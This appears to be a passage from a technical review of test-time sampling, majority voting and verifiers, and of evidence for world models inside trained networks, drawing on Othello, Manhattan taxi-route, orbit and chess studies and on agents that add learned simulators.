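Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derived the level at which voting stops improving. As the number of samples grows, the share that give each answer approaches the probability the model assigns to it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. Across a benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the *modal ceiling*. On any problem where the most probable answer is wrong but the model can still produce the correct one, coverage approaches 100% while the vote's accuracy approaches zero.

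*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved that the accuracy of voting converges to a limit set by the model's distribution of answers. It also showed that weighting the votes with a reward model raises this limit, as long as the reward model scores correct answers higher on average than incorrect ones.

Bay and Yearick then measured the gap between coverage and voting on samples that other researchers had released. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K samples from the smaller Llama model, coverage reached 100%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. A second data set contained 256 answers from an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage was 88%, but voting accuracy was only 45% and hardly improved after about 64 samples.

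Voting was still much better than asking once, since a single answer was correct only about 27% of the time. The model was right more than half the time on just 20% of the problems. On the other problems that voting got right, the correct answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were spread across different answers. The paper's title is accurate for individual problems, but on both data sets the average accuracy levelled off without noticeably falling.

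Bay and Yearick also derive a separate limit, which concerns how precisely repeated samples measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. It has no bearing on which answer to return. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n attempts provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. For the smaller Llama model on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two independent ones. Researchers who want a more precise benchmark score should therefore add problems instead of samples.

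### Imperfect verifiers

Best-of-n can avoid the limit on voting, because a good verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. But even a low verifier error rate greatly reduces accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this on GSM8K questions with a model of about one billion weights. A perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers to each question reached 77.2%. Randomly reversing 10% of its verdicts lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, below the 45.5% from majority voting. A verifier that checked only whether an answer had the right format reached 21.3%, barely better than the 20.9% from a single sample.

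If 2 of the 32 answers are correct, a verifier with a 10% error rate accepts on average 1.8 of them and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then more likely to be wrong than right.

Verifiers that give graded scores have a related weakness. The highest score often goes to an answer the verifier overrates. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If the winner scores 30 points above average, quality and error each contribute 15 of those points on average. The winner's expected advantage in quality over the average answer is therefore half its advantage in score.

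Choosing the answer with the top score is still worthwhile. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 32 scores is on average about 29 points above the mean, and the answer that received it is about 15 points better than the mean. A perfect verifier would choose an answer about 21 points better than the mean.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves the general version. When score and quality are both measured in standard deviations, the winner's expected quality is the expected top score multiplied by ρ, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. In the example, ρ is 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the verifier achieves about 71% of the possible gain.

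In this model, extra samples always help, but they help more slowly when the verifier is poor. Reddy M and Karmakar found that in practice extra samples can make the result worse. They tested a verifier that judged short programs by surface features, such as their length and which operations they contained. The chosen programs improved with up to about 512 candidates, then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, the chosen program gave the right output in only 10% of test cases, compared with 83% when the researchers ran every candidate. In a larger family of programs, quality levelled off without falling. Language models acting as judges did better than the formula predicted. Their scores correlated only weakly (about 0.12) with true quality, but with 32 samples they still achieved 74% of a perfect verifier's result because they ranked the top candidates well.

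### What makes an answer easy to check

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when language models succeed as verifiers. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o each solve problems and check the others' solutions, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging a solution correct or incorrect.

Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easy, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On harder problems, verifiers often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong.

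Wrong solutions were harder to catch when they came from a stronger model. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models often reason consistently from an early mistake. On the hardest problems, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results little more than using a model with 7 billion weights. These models are now old, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the difficulty of catching strong models' errors suggests that checking does not automatically get easier as models improve.

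If a verifier works by solving the problem, best-of-n may not test whether it can recognize a correct answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that, on questions about videos, a verifier that beats the majority vote may just be better at answering the questions than the model that wrote the candidates. After controlling for this, the paper still found some gains from selection, including 7.94 percentage points over voting when the verifier was a different model. It also found that some weak verifiers relied on an answer's position in the list instead of the video.

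A verifier can also make the same mistake as the generator. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, added a false statement to descriptions of programming tasks, such as saying that a list is sorted when it may not be. The generator wrote 64 programs, and the verifier wrote tests from the same description to choose between them. On one benchmark, the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B selected were correct for 85.8% of tasks without the false statements and 72.0% with them. The share of tasks with at least one correct program fell less, from 90.5% to 84.0%. With the false statements, the verifier wrote fewer of the tests that would have exposed the mistake, which were those with inputs that contradicted the statement, such as unsorted lists.

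In the main comparison, which used a smaller model, adding more tests from the same verifier raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and drawing more programs lowered it slightly. A separate robustness check that did not rely on the false statement raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The set-up is rather unfair to the models, since a careful programmer who believed the description could make the same mistake. But it resembles the van problem in the previous section, where a solver found the best load for a formulation with a missing rule. In both cases, a check that starts from the same wrong description can't find the error.

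Checking a fact differs from checking a calculation, because a model may recognise a fact it cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and after further training on other material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to verify it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as true, so a verifier in that state can't choose between them.

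Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in leading models. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong score to judge separately, the model therefore accepts only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. This kind of selection doesn't require predicting outcomes, so it doesn't test whether the model has a world model.

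### How much selectors recover

The strongest recent result for a trained selector is in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), where a trained verifier chose among 32 attempts at Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both correct and incorrect attempts, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%. This shows that a network can learn to select very well. But anyone can check a Countdown solution with arithmetic, so a learned verifier isn't necessary for this puzzle.

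Gains on competition mathematics are smaller. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that processes the internal activations from all the candidate answers together, so it can use the agreement between them. It scored 58.7% when choosing among 64 answers to each AMC12 problem, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. The advantage was consistent only with 16 or more samples.

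Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that combining scores with votes works better than using either alone. On the AIME 2025 competition, with 32 samples, majority voting reached 66.6% accuracy and choosing the answer with the top score reached 60.8%. A method that averaged the scores for each answer and penalised answers with few votes reached 69.1%. The penalty protects against the overrated answers described above, because a wrong answer with one very high score rarely appears in many other samples.

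General-purpose models can also choose among attempts without special training. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt computer tasks such as configuring servers and processing data, 32 times each. They asked several models to pick a successful attempt from the written record. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, chose better than the small models. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), the selector compared eight of GPT-5.4 nano's attempts to repair real software. *GRACE* (2026) covers questions about tables of data.

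The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection each method closed:

| Study and task | Method | One attempt | Selected answer | Perfect selection | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GRACE*, data questions | Trained or prompted selector | 62.9% | 66.9% | 77.6% | 27% |
| Bay and Yearick, MATH | Majority vote | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, easier tasks | GLM-5.2 | 42.0% | 64.6% | 85.0% | 53% |
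| Suvarna and colleagues, harder tasks | GLM-5.2 | 21.6% | 44.0% | 56.2% | 65% |
| *Inference-Time Amplification*, software repair | Comparing attempts | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not generating one. The first rows of the table fit this conclusion better than the last. In the software experiment, better selection could have added only 2.6 percentage points, while 21% of the problems had no correct attempt. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) also found that generation was the main limit on a set of visual puzzles, where choosing candidates by their scores on each puzzle's worked examples achieved about 95% of what perfect selection could have.

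A selector also has to reject every candidate when all of them are wrong. The selector in *GRACE* chose a correct answer 86.3% of the time when there was one. When there was none, it rejected the whole set only 10.2% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer.

### The best of the sample and the best possible

In nearly all of these experiments, an answer is either correct or incorrect. Reddy M and Karmakar's program experiments are an exception, because a program could pass some of its test cases and fail others. Finding the optimum requires telling better valid answers from worse ones, such as the courier's six-block route from the eight-block one, and few of the studies test this.

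When the objective is explicit, though, this kind of selection can be easy. Suppose a model proposes loads for the courier's van, and each proposal has a 5% chance of being optimal. A set of 32 proposals includes an optimal load 81% of the time, and a simple program can find it by checking the weights and adding up the payments, even if it appears only once and most of the other proposals are poor. Jiang and colleagues improved their trained solver's results this way, by sampling several solutions and keeping the best.

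The program can't determine whether the best of its 32 samples is optimal. More samples may yield a better load, but proving that no better one exists requires a bound like the ones in the previous section. Sampling also can't find an optimal load if the model never proposes one. So on problems with an explicit objective, the hard parts are generating the optimum and proving that it is optimal. If nobody can calculate the objective, as with the quality of an essay, a verifier has to estimate it and may again give the top score to an overrated answer.

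### Exact checkers

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts only one of 10,000 attempts, that proof is correct, however convincing the others look. The system can return any proof the program accepts, so its success rate equals coverage. Brown and colleagues selected answers to formal mathematics problems this way, and later systems have used machine-checked proofs to establish new results.

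The language model only has to produce a correct proof often enough. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include one. Premise 2 of the world-model argument is therefore false here, because the system compares attempts by testing them and the model doesn't have to predict what any of them will lead to. The checker does evaluate the attempts, but it does this by applying fixed rules to finished proofs, without forecasting anything.

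Unit tests are less exact. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On a programming-contest benchmark, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark listed as correct. A program may also pass its tests and still be wrong. A proof assistant avoids these errors but, like a solver, it works only from the formal statement it receives.

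An exact checker can also certify that a solution is optimal by verifying a proof that no better one exists. If it verified a formal version of the argument that no route is shorter than six blocks, any valid six-block route would certainly be optimal, even if the model that found it had not compared it with any other.

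## Tests for world models inside trained networks

Premise 3 of the world-model argument is about what the network itself contains, even though a solver or a proof checker can compensate for a language model that predicts outcomes badly. Researchers have tested this premise in three ways. The first is to try to read the state of the world from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The second is to change those activations and see whether the output changes to match. The third ignores the internals and checks whether the network's answers fit any single world, for example whether all its driving directions could come from one street map.

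Most of these experiments use small networks that researchers train from scratch on one task, so that they know the true state and the rules exactly. Many of the networks are transformers, like current language models, and learn by predicting the next token, but they are not trained on ordinary text. A success shows that this kind of training can produce a world model, which counts against the claim that language models cannot have one. A failure shows less, since a larger network with broader training might succeed.

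### Reading and changing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data gave each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

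Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the activations as its input, to test whether the network kept track of the board. They trained the probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% on an untrained network, so the probe was not just working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

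A simpler, linear probe did badly, with an error rate of at least 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can succeed on the same network, depending on whether the labels are fixed by colour or switch with the player whose turn it is. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a state, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

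A successful probe may find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board, such as one with a single white disc turned black, and let the network finish its computation. They found that this could make the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its encoding of the board.

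By the first section's definitions, an encoding of the board is only a state representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) explains that research on Othello networks uses "world model" more loosely, for a representation or mapping of a world. The stricter sense arguably applies too, because each time the network reads a move, its encoding updates to the resulting board, including the flipped discs. But these updates follow moves already in the text. To choose good moves, the network would also have to work out the boards that possible moves would produce, then score them. Its training on random legal moves did not reward this.

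### Shortest routes from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied almost exactly the courier's problem. They turned Manhattan taxi trips into lists, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random ones, without giving either network the street map, which has 4,580 intersections.

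Vafa and colleagues asked the first network for directions between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The network came close to finding the optimum reliably, by the standard of the first section. Nearly all of its turns were legal, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations.

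Legal moves alone are poor evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same onward directions are possible and the network should accept the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability of at least 1%. In the *distinction* test, the two routes lead to different situations. If a continuation is possible after only one of the routes, the network should accept it only after that route.

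They also added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that left the destination reachable.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top predicted turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (precision) | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (precision / recall) | 35% / 20% | 99% / 100% |
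| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | at least 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | at least 99% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The distinction test is a rather unfair measure of the network trained on shortest routes, because it penalises rejecting legal turns that would lengthen the trip, which a good policy should reject. The compression test doesn't have this problem, since the best way onward depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. The compression score of 10% is therefore the more damaging result.

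Training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of routes would have no detour. The network completed 69% of routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. Their program added a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors in reading a correct map therefore do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

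The 97% result matters for premise 2 because it shows that an incoherent model was good enough for ordinary trips. The network found the best route nearly every time without a coherent map, but it got lost when a detour forced it off that route. This is compatible with the theorem that a model can be recovered from a sufficiently general agent's choices, because this network pursued only one kind of goal and was competent only along its own routes.

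On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and its play stayed almost entirely legal after forced detours. A similar network trained on championship games did badly on all three. In both domains, networks built more coherent models when their training covered more of what can happen, including choices a sensible player or driver would avoid.

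### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also have faults that appear only when someone uses it for something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a network learns from a few examples of a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

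m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. A network that already represents masses and positions should learn this easily.

The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit these predictions, and it found a different law of gravity in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

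Nobody acts on the planets in this experiment, so it does not directly test for a world model as defined in the first section. It is still relevant because someone who knows the force can work out what would happen if a rocket pushed a planet off course, which someone who can only continue familiar curves cannot do.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the experimental set-up caused much of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates written as ordinary numbers, with random noise added so that the networks learned to correct small errors.

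The networks learned different things depending on how much history they received. When a network received the last 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from it almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). When a network received only the last two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues compare the first network to Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and the second to Newton, who explained them. The first network made more accurate predictions.

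This reply shows that transformers can learn to represent the force, but on an easier task. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, stellar masses varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to predict the third when the mass is unknown. They also relied on probes instead of testing whether the networks could use the force in a new task.

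Vafa and colleagues found a more informative kind of error in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task. Whether that is "adequate", in the words of premise 3, depends on which task the network is given next.

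Their general scores for how far a network relies on the true state are harder to interpret. For the Othello transformer, pretraining left one score at about 0.70 and lowered the other from 0.84 to 0.62, an apparent step backwards. But pretraining also raised the network's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it was trained to judge which colour had more discs on the board, so it must have learned something about the board that it could reuse.

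### Strong chess without search

Chess is a better test of premise 2, because a chess network has to choose good moves instead of merely legal ones. Chess programs normally *search*, meaning they use the rules to generate possible future positions and then evaluate them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues studied how well a network can play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance.

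Against humans in fast games, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, very few of which started from a position in the training data. But in a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that had supplied its training data. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points in games between them.

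The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In such positions, many moves have almost the same chance of success, and the network sometimes switched between plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in these positions, so the network's rating against humans was not achieved entirely without search.

With a smaller network, they compared three things it could learn to predict:

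| What the network predicts | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after a given move | Picks the move with the highest value | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Chance of winning from a given position | Uses the rules to make each legal move, then evaluates the new position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Stockfish's best move | Picks the most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

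Only the method in the second row uses a world model when it chooses a move, by applying the rules of chess one move ahead. The network in the first row predicts how good the outcome will be without predicting the next position. The network in the third row is purely a policy. Ruoss and colleagues think the first method performed best mainly because it had more training data, since each position provides a separate estimate for every legal move.

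Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that a system must predict the states that follow each option. Predicting a single number for each option was enough for very strong play. Predicting future positions was still essential, but Stockfish did that earlier, using the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce the training data. The results also don't show that a network can reliably find the *best* move this way, since even the best of the smaller networks often disagreed with Stockfish.

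### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays without a search program might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, another leading chess program. The researchers ran the network without Leela's usual search. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so they could examine the activations for one square at a time.

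"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the board that altered the right move. They ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed board. Replacing those for the landing square of the *third* move (the rook's, in the example) was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive of the other squares typically had less than a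 third of that effect, measured in log odds.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, had almost as strong an effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

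This is good evidence that the network uses a prediction of its own future move when it chooses the current one. It supports the first section's argument for premise 2, that a policy that works almost everywhere must contain the effects of actions in some form. It also counts against the strong version of premise 3, because a transformer learned to look ahead without anyone building a separate module for it.

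The evidence is limited because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult puzzles and did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as it would need to do to choose the best option. A network can also look ahead without the result determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same network and concluded that learned priors override its look-ahead. That paper also explains that Leela's network is trained to match how often a search program explored each move. This training gave the network an unusually direct incentive to learn look-ahead, which a language model that only predicts text may not have.

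### Tests on language models

Researchers have fewer clear results for general language models, because they cannot list everything the training text describes. One solution is to test the models on a very small world. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true, with a compression score of 21%. The best score for any model was 53%. These models are now old, and it would be useful to repeat the test with models that write long reasoning traces.

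Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on three such models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the forces at 10 of them, labeled only as "outcomes". The model had to predict the forces at the rest, and most of the predictions were poor.

However, the models may have failed for reasons other than lacking a model of gravity. In the paper's printed example, multiplying each known outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 every time. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could therefore find the missing values by division. The models had to recognise the problem and then do this division hundreds of times in text, so a poor answer could mean that they did not recognise it or did not carry out the calculations.

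In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested language models' physical understanding by giving them code for drawings of pulley systems and asking for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies the force of a pull. The models gave the exact value only slightly more often than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. They also took the number of ropes and pulleys into account and ignored irrelevant details such as ceiling height. Counting pulleys would produce much the same pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that language models have a model of how pulleys work.

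In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with a fake one whose parts were not connected. They correctly gave the working system the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time. But their explanations never mentioned the missing connections and often treated both systems as working, which suggests that a written explanation can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that is separate from the reasoning they write down. The models may instead have favored the working systems because those drawings looked more like the ones in the training data.

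Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, found a similar gap in problems like that of the courier's van. They gave five models instances of four optimisation problems, including knapsack and job-shop scheduling, and asked for facts about each instance. The models reliably found numbers stated in the text, such as a knapsack's capacity, but did much worse when they had to calculate one, such as an average weight. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the 70-billion-parameter model but made the 3-billion-parameter model worse.

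Probes recovered some of the information the models failed to state. Da Ros and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' activations to predict which of several algorithms would do best on each instance, and this worked about as well as using features designed by experts. Because the classifier made the predictions, the result does not show that the language models anticipate how an algorithm will perform. The researchers also warn that a probe may rely on correlations. For example, a network with more links has a longer description, so a probe could estimate the number of links from the length alone.

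Even so, if a model's activations contain more information about a problem than its answers do, a model that chooses a poor load for the van may still have represented the parcels.

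## Experiments that add a world model

If language models choose badly because they cannot predict outcomes, supplying the predictions should improve their choices. Researchers can test this by adding a world model to an agent (here, a language model that acts step by step in an environment). It is hard to keep everything else the same, because adding a world model usually also adds computation or training data, and either could improve the agent's choices for reasons unrelated to prediction.

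### How a prediction changes a choice

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of this research, describes the usual procedure. The agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule picks the action with the best predicted result. The agent carries out that action, observes the actual result and repeats the procedure. Ideally, experiments compare this agent with the same agent choosing without predictions, given the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation.

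Suppose that today the courier can cross the river by the bridge in 12 minutes or drive round by the ring road in 15. The world model predicts 16 minutes for the bridge and 15 for the ring road. The courier takes the ring road and loses three minutes, even though the prediction for the ring road was exactly right. If the model had overestimated both routes by ten minutes, its predictions would have been much worse, but the courier would have correctly chosen the bridge.

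The choice of route depends on the difference between the predicted travel times. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε minutes, the route with the shortest predicted time is at most 2ε minutes slower than the best candidate. The gap can reach 2ε if the model overestimates the faster route's time by ε and underestimates the slower route's time by ε.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, use the same reasoning to limit how much worse an agent's action can be, on average, than the best possible one:

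loss ≤ coverage gap + selection gap + 2ε + λ log N

The *coverage gap* is how much worse the best of the N candidates is than the best possible action. The *selection gap* is how much worse the agent's final choice is than an average of the candidates weighted toward those with better predicted results. The last term arises because the method gives some weight to every candidate, and λ controls how evenly it spreads that weight. Perfect prediction and scoring would remove only the 2ε term, so an accurate forecast of how long the bridge takes would not help an agent that never considers the bridge.

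Lu and colleagues tested their method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, such as finding an object and heating it. With Gemma 4 26B, an agent that reasons and acts without a world model completed 20.1% of the tasks, while their agent completed 65.7%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, the success rate with Qwen3.5-9B fell from 34.4% to 32.2%, or two tasks out of 90.

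The large gain on ALFWorld is weak evidence that prediction itself helps, because the full agent also considered several candidates at each step and kept a memory of what had worked. Another system that used a language model to predict outcomes completed only 16.4% of the ALFWorld tasks with Gemma.

### Early simulators and compounding errors

In 2023, Shibo Hao and colleagues used one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. They explored possible sequences of actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to sequences that look promising. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, this allowed a model with 33 billion weights to beat GPT-4 in Blocksworld when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step without searching.

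The world model here was the same network that proposed the actions, so adding it gave the system no new knowledge about blocks. If its predictions were good enough to guide a successful search, the network already had a usable world model of the puzzle, which counts against premise 3. But the search also ran the network many more times and scored actions partly by the probability the network assigned them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

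In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave language models a state from a text game and an action, and checked whether the models predicted the next state exactly. They report that even strong models had only modest accuracy when something in the state changed. The models had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the game makes by itself between the player's actions.

Training on recorded transitions helps greatly. The survey cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though results are much lower on a simulated shopping site. But a model that predicts several steps ahead bases each prediction on the last. If errors are independent, a model with 99% single-step accuracy has a 74% chance of predicting 30 steps in a row correctly, and a model with 95% accuracy has a 21% chance.

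An agent can avoid most of this by predicting one step, acting and looking again, as Lu and colleagues' agent does. But an agent that plans this way may miss an action that helps only later, such as driving away from the destination to reach a faster road.

### Writing the rules as code

Another way to limit compounding errors is to have the language model write the world model as a program. In "Code World Models for General Game Playing" (2025), Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues had a language model translate the rules of games into Python. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to play out possible continuations before each move. According to the survey, this system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in most of the games tested.

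A correct program predicts the hundredth move as reliably as the first, and running it takes far less computation than having a language model predict each position. But this experiment added both a world model and a search program, so the better play is evidence for the combination. The result counts against the idea that language models lack knowledge of what moves do, because a language model wrote the rules that the search used. The work is divided in the same way when a language model formulates a problem for an outside solver.

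The method has the same weakness, since the search will exploit any mistake in the code. Li and colleagues recommend it for environments with fixed rules, such as games and software tools, but think open-ended environments, such as much of the web, still need a language model as the simulator. The experiment measured how well the system played against an opponent, which doesn't show how often it found the best move.

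### When other people act too

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the game to separate predicting the result of a set of orders under the rules from predicting which orders the other players will give.

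They trained small language models on records of human games to predict the next board. Sometimes the model received every player's orders and sometimes only one player's. A rules program could work out the true result of any orders, including ones that nobody had given. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Everyone's orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Next board exactly right | 65.1% | 20.8% |
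| Fifth board exactly right, working from the real fourth board | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Fifth board exactly right, working from its own predictions | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Games that succeed inside the simulation | 55.6% | 82.8% |
| Games that succeed when the same plans are replayed in the real game | 50.6% | 42.2% |

With 16 times as much training data, the model predicted 93.8% of next boards exactly when it knew everyone's orders, but only 24.4% when it did not. So it could learn the rules very well, and the remaining difficulty was predicting the other players' orders. Some of that difficulty may be unavoidable. When DipNet, a program trained on far more human games, guessed those orders and the rules program worked out the results, the two together still predicted only 24.7% of boards exactly.

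The last two rows come from games in which DipNet chose the orders for every player except those the language model imagined. An agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. When DipNet played the agent's side in the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. In a simulation where the language model imagined the opponents, the agent succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the same orders succeeded in only 42.2% of real games. The imagined opponents were apparently much easier than the real ones.

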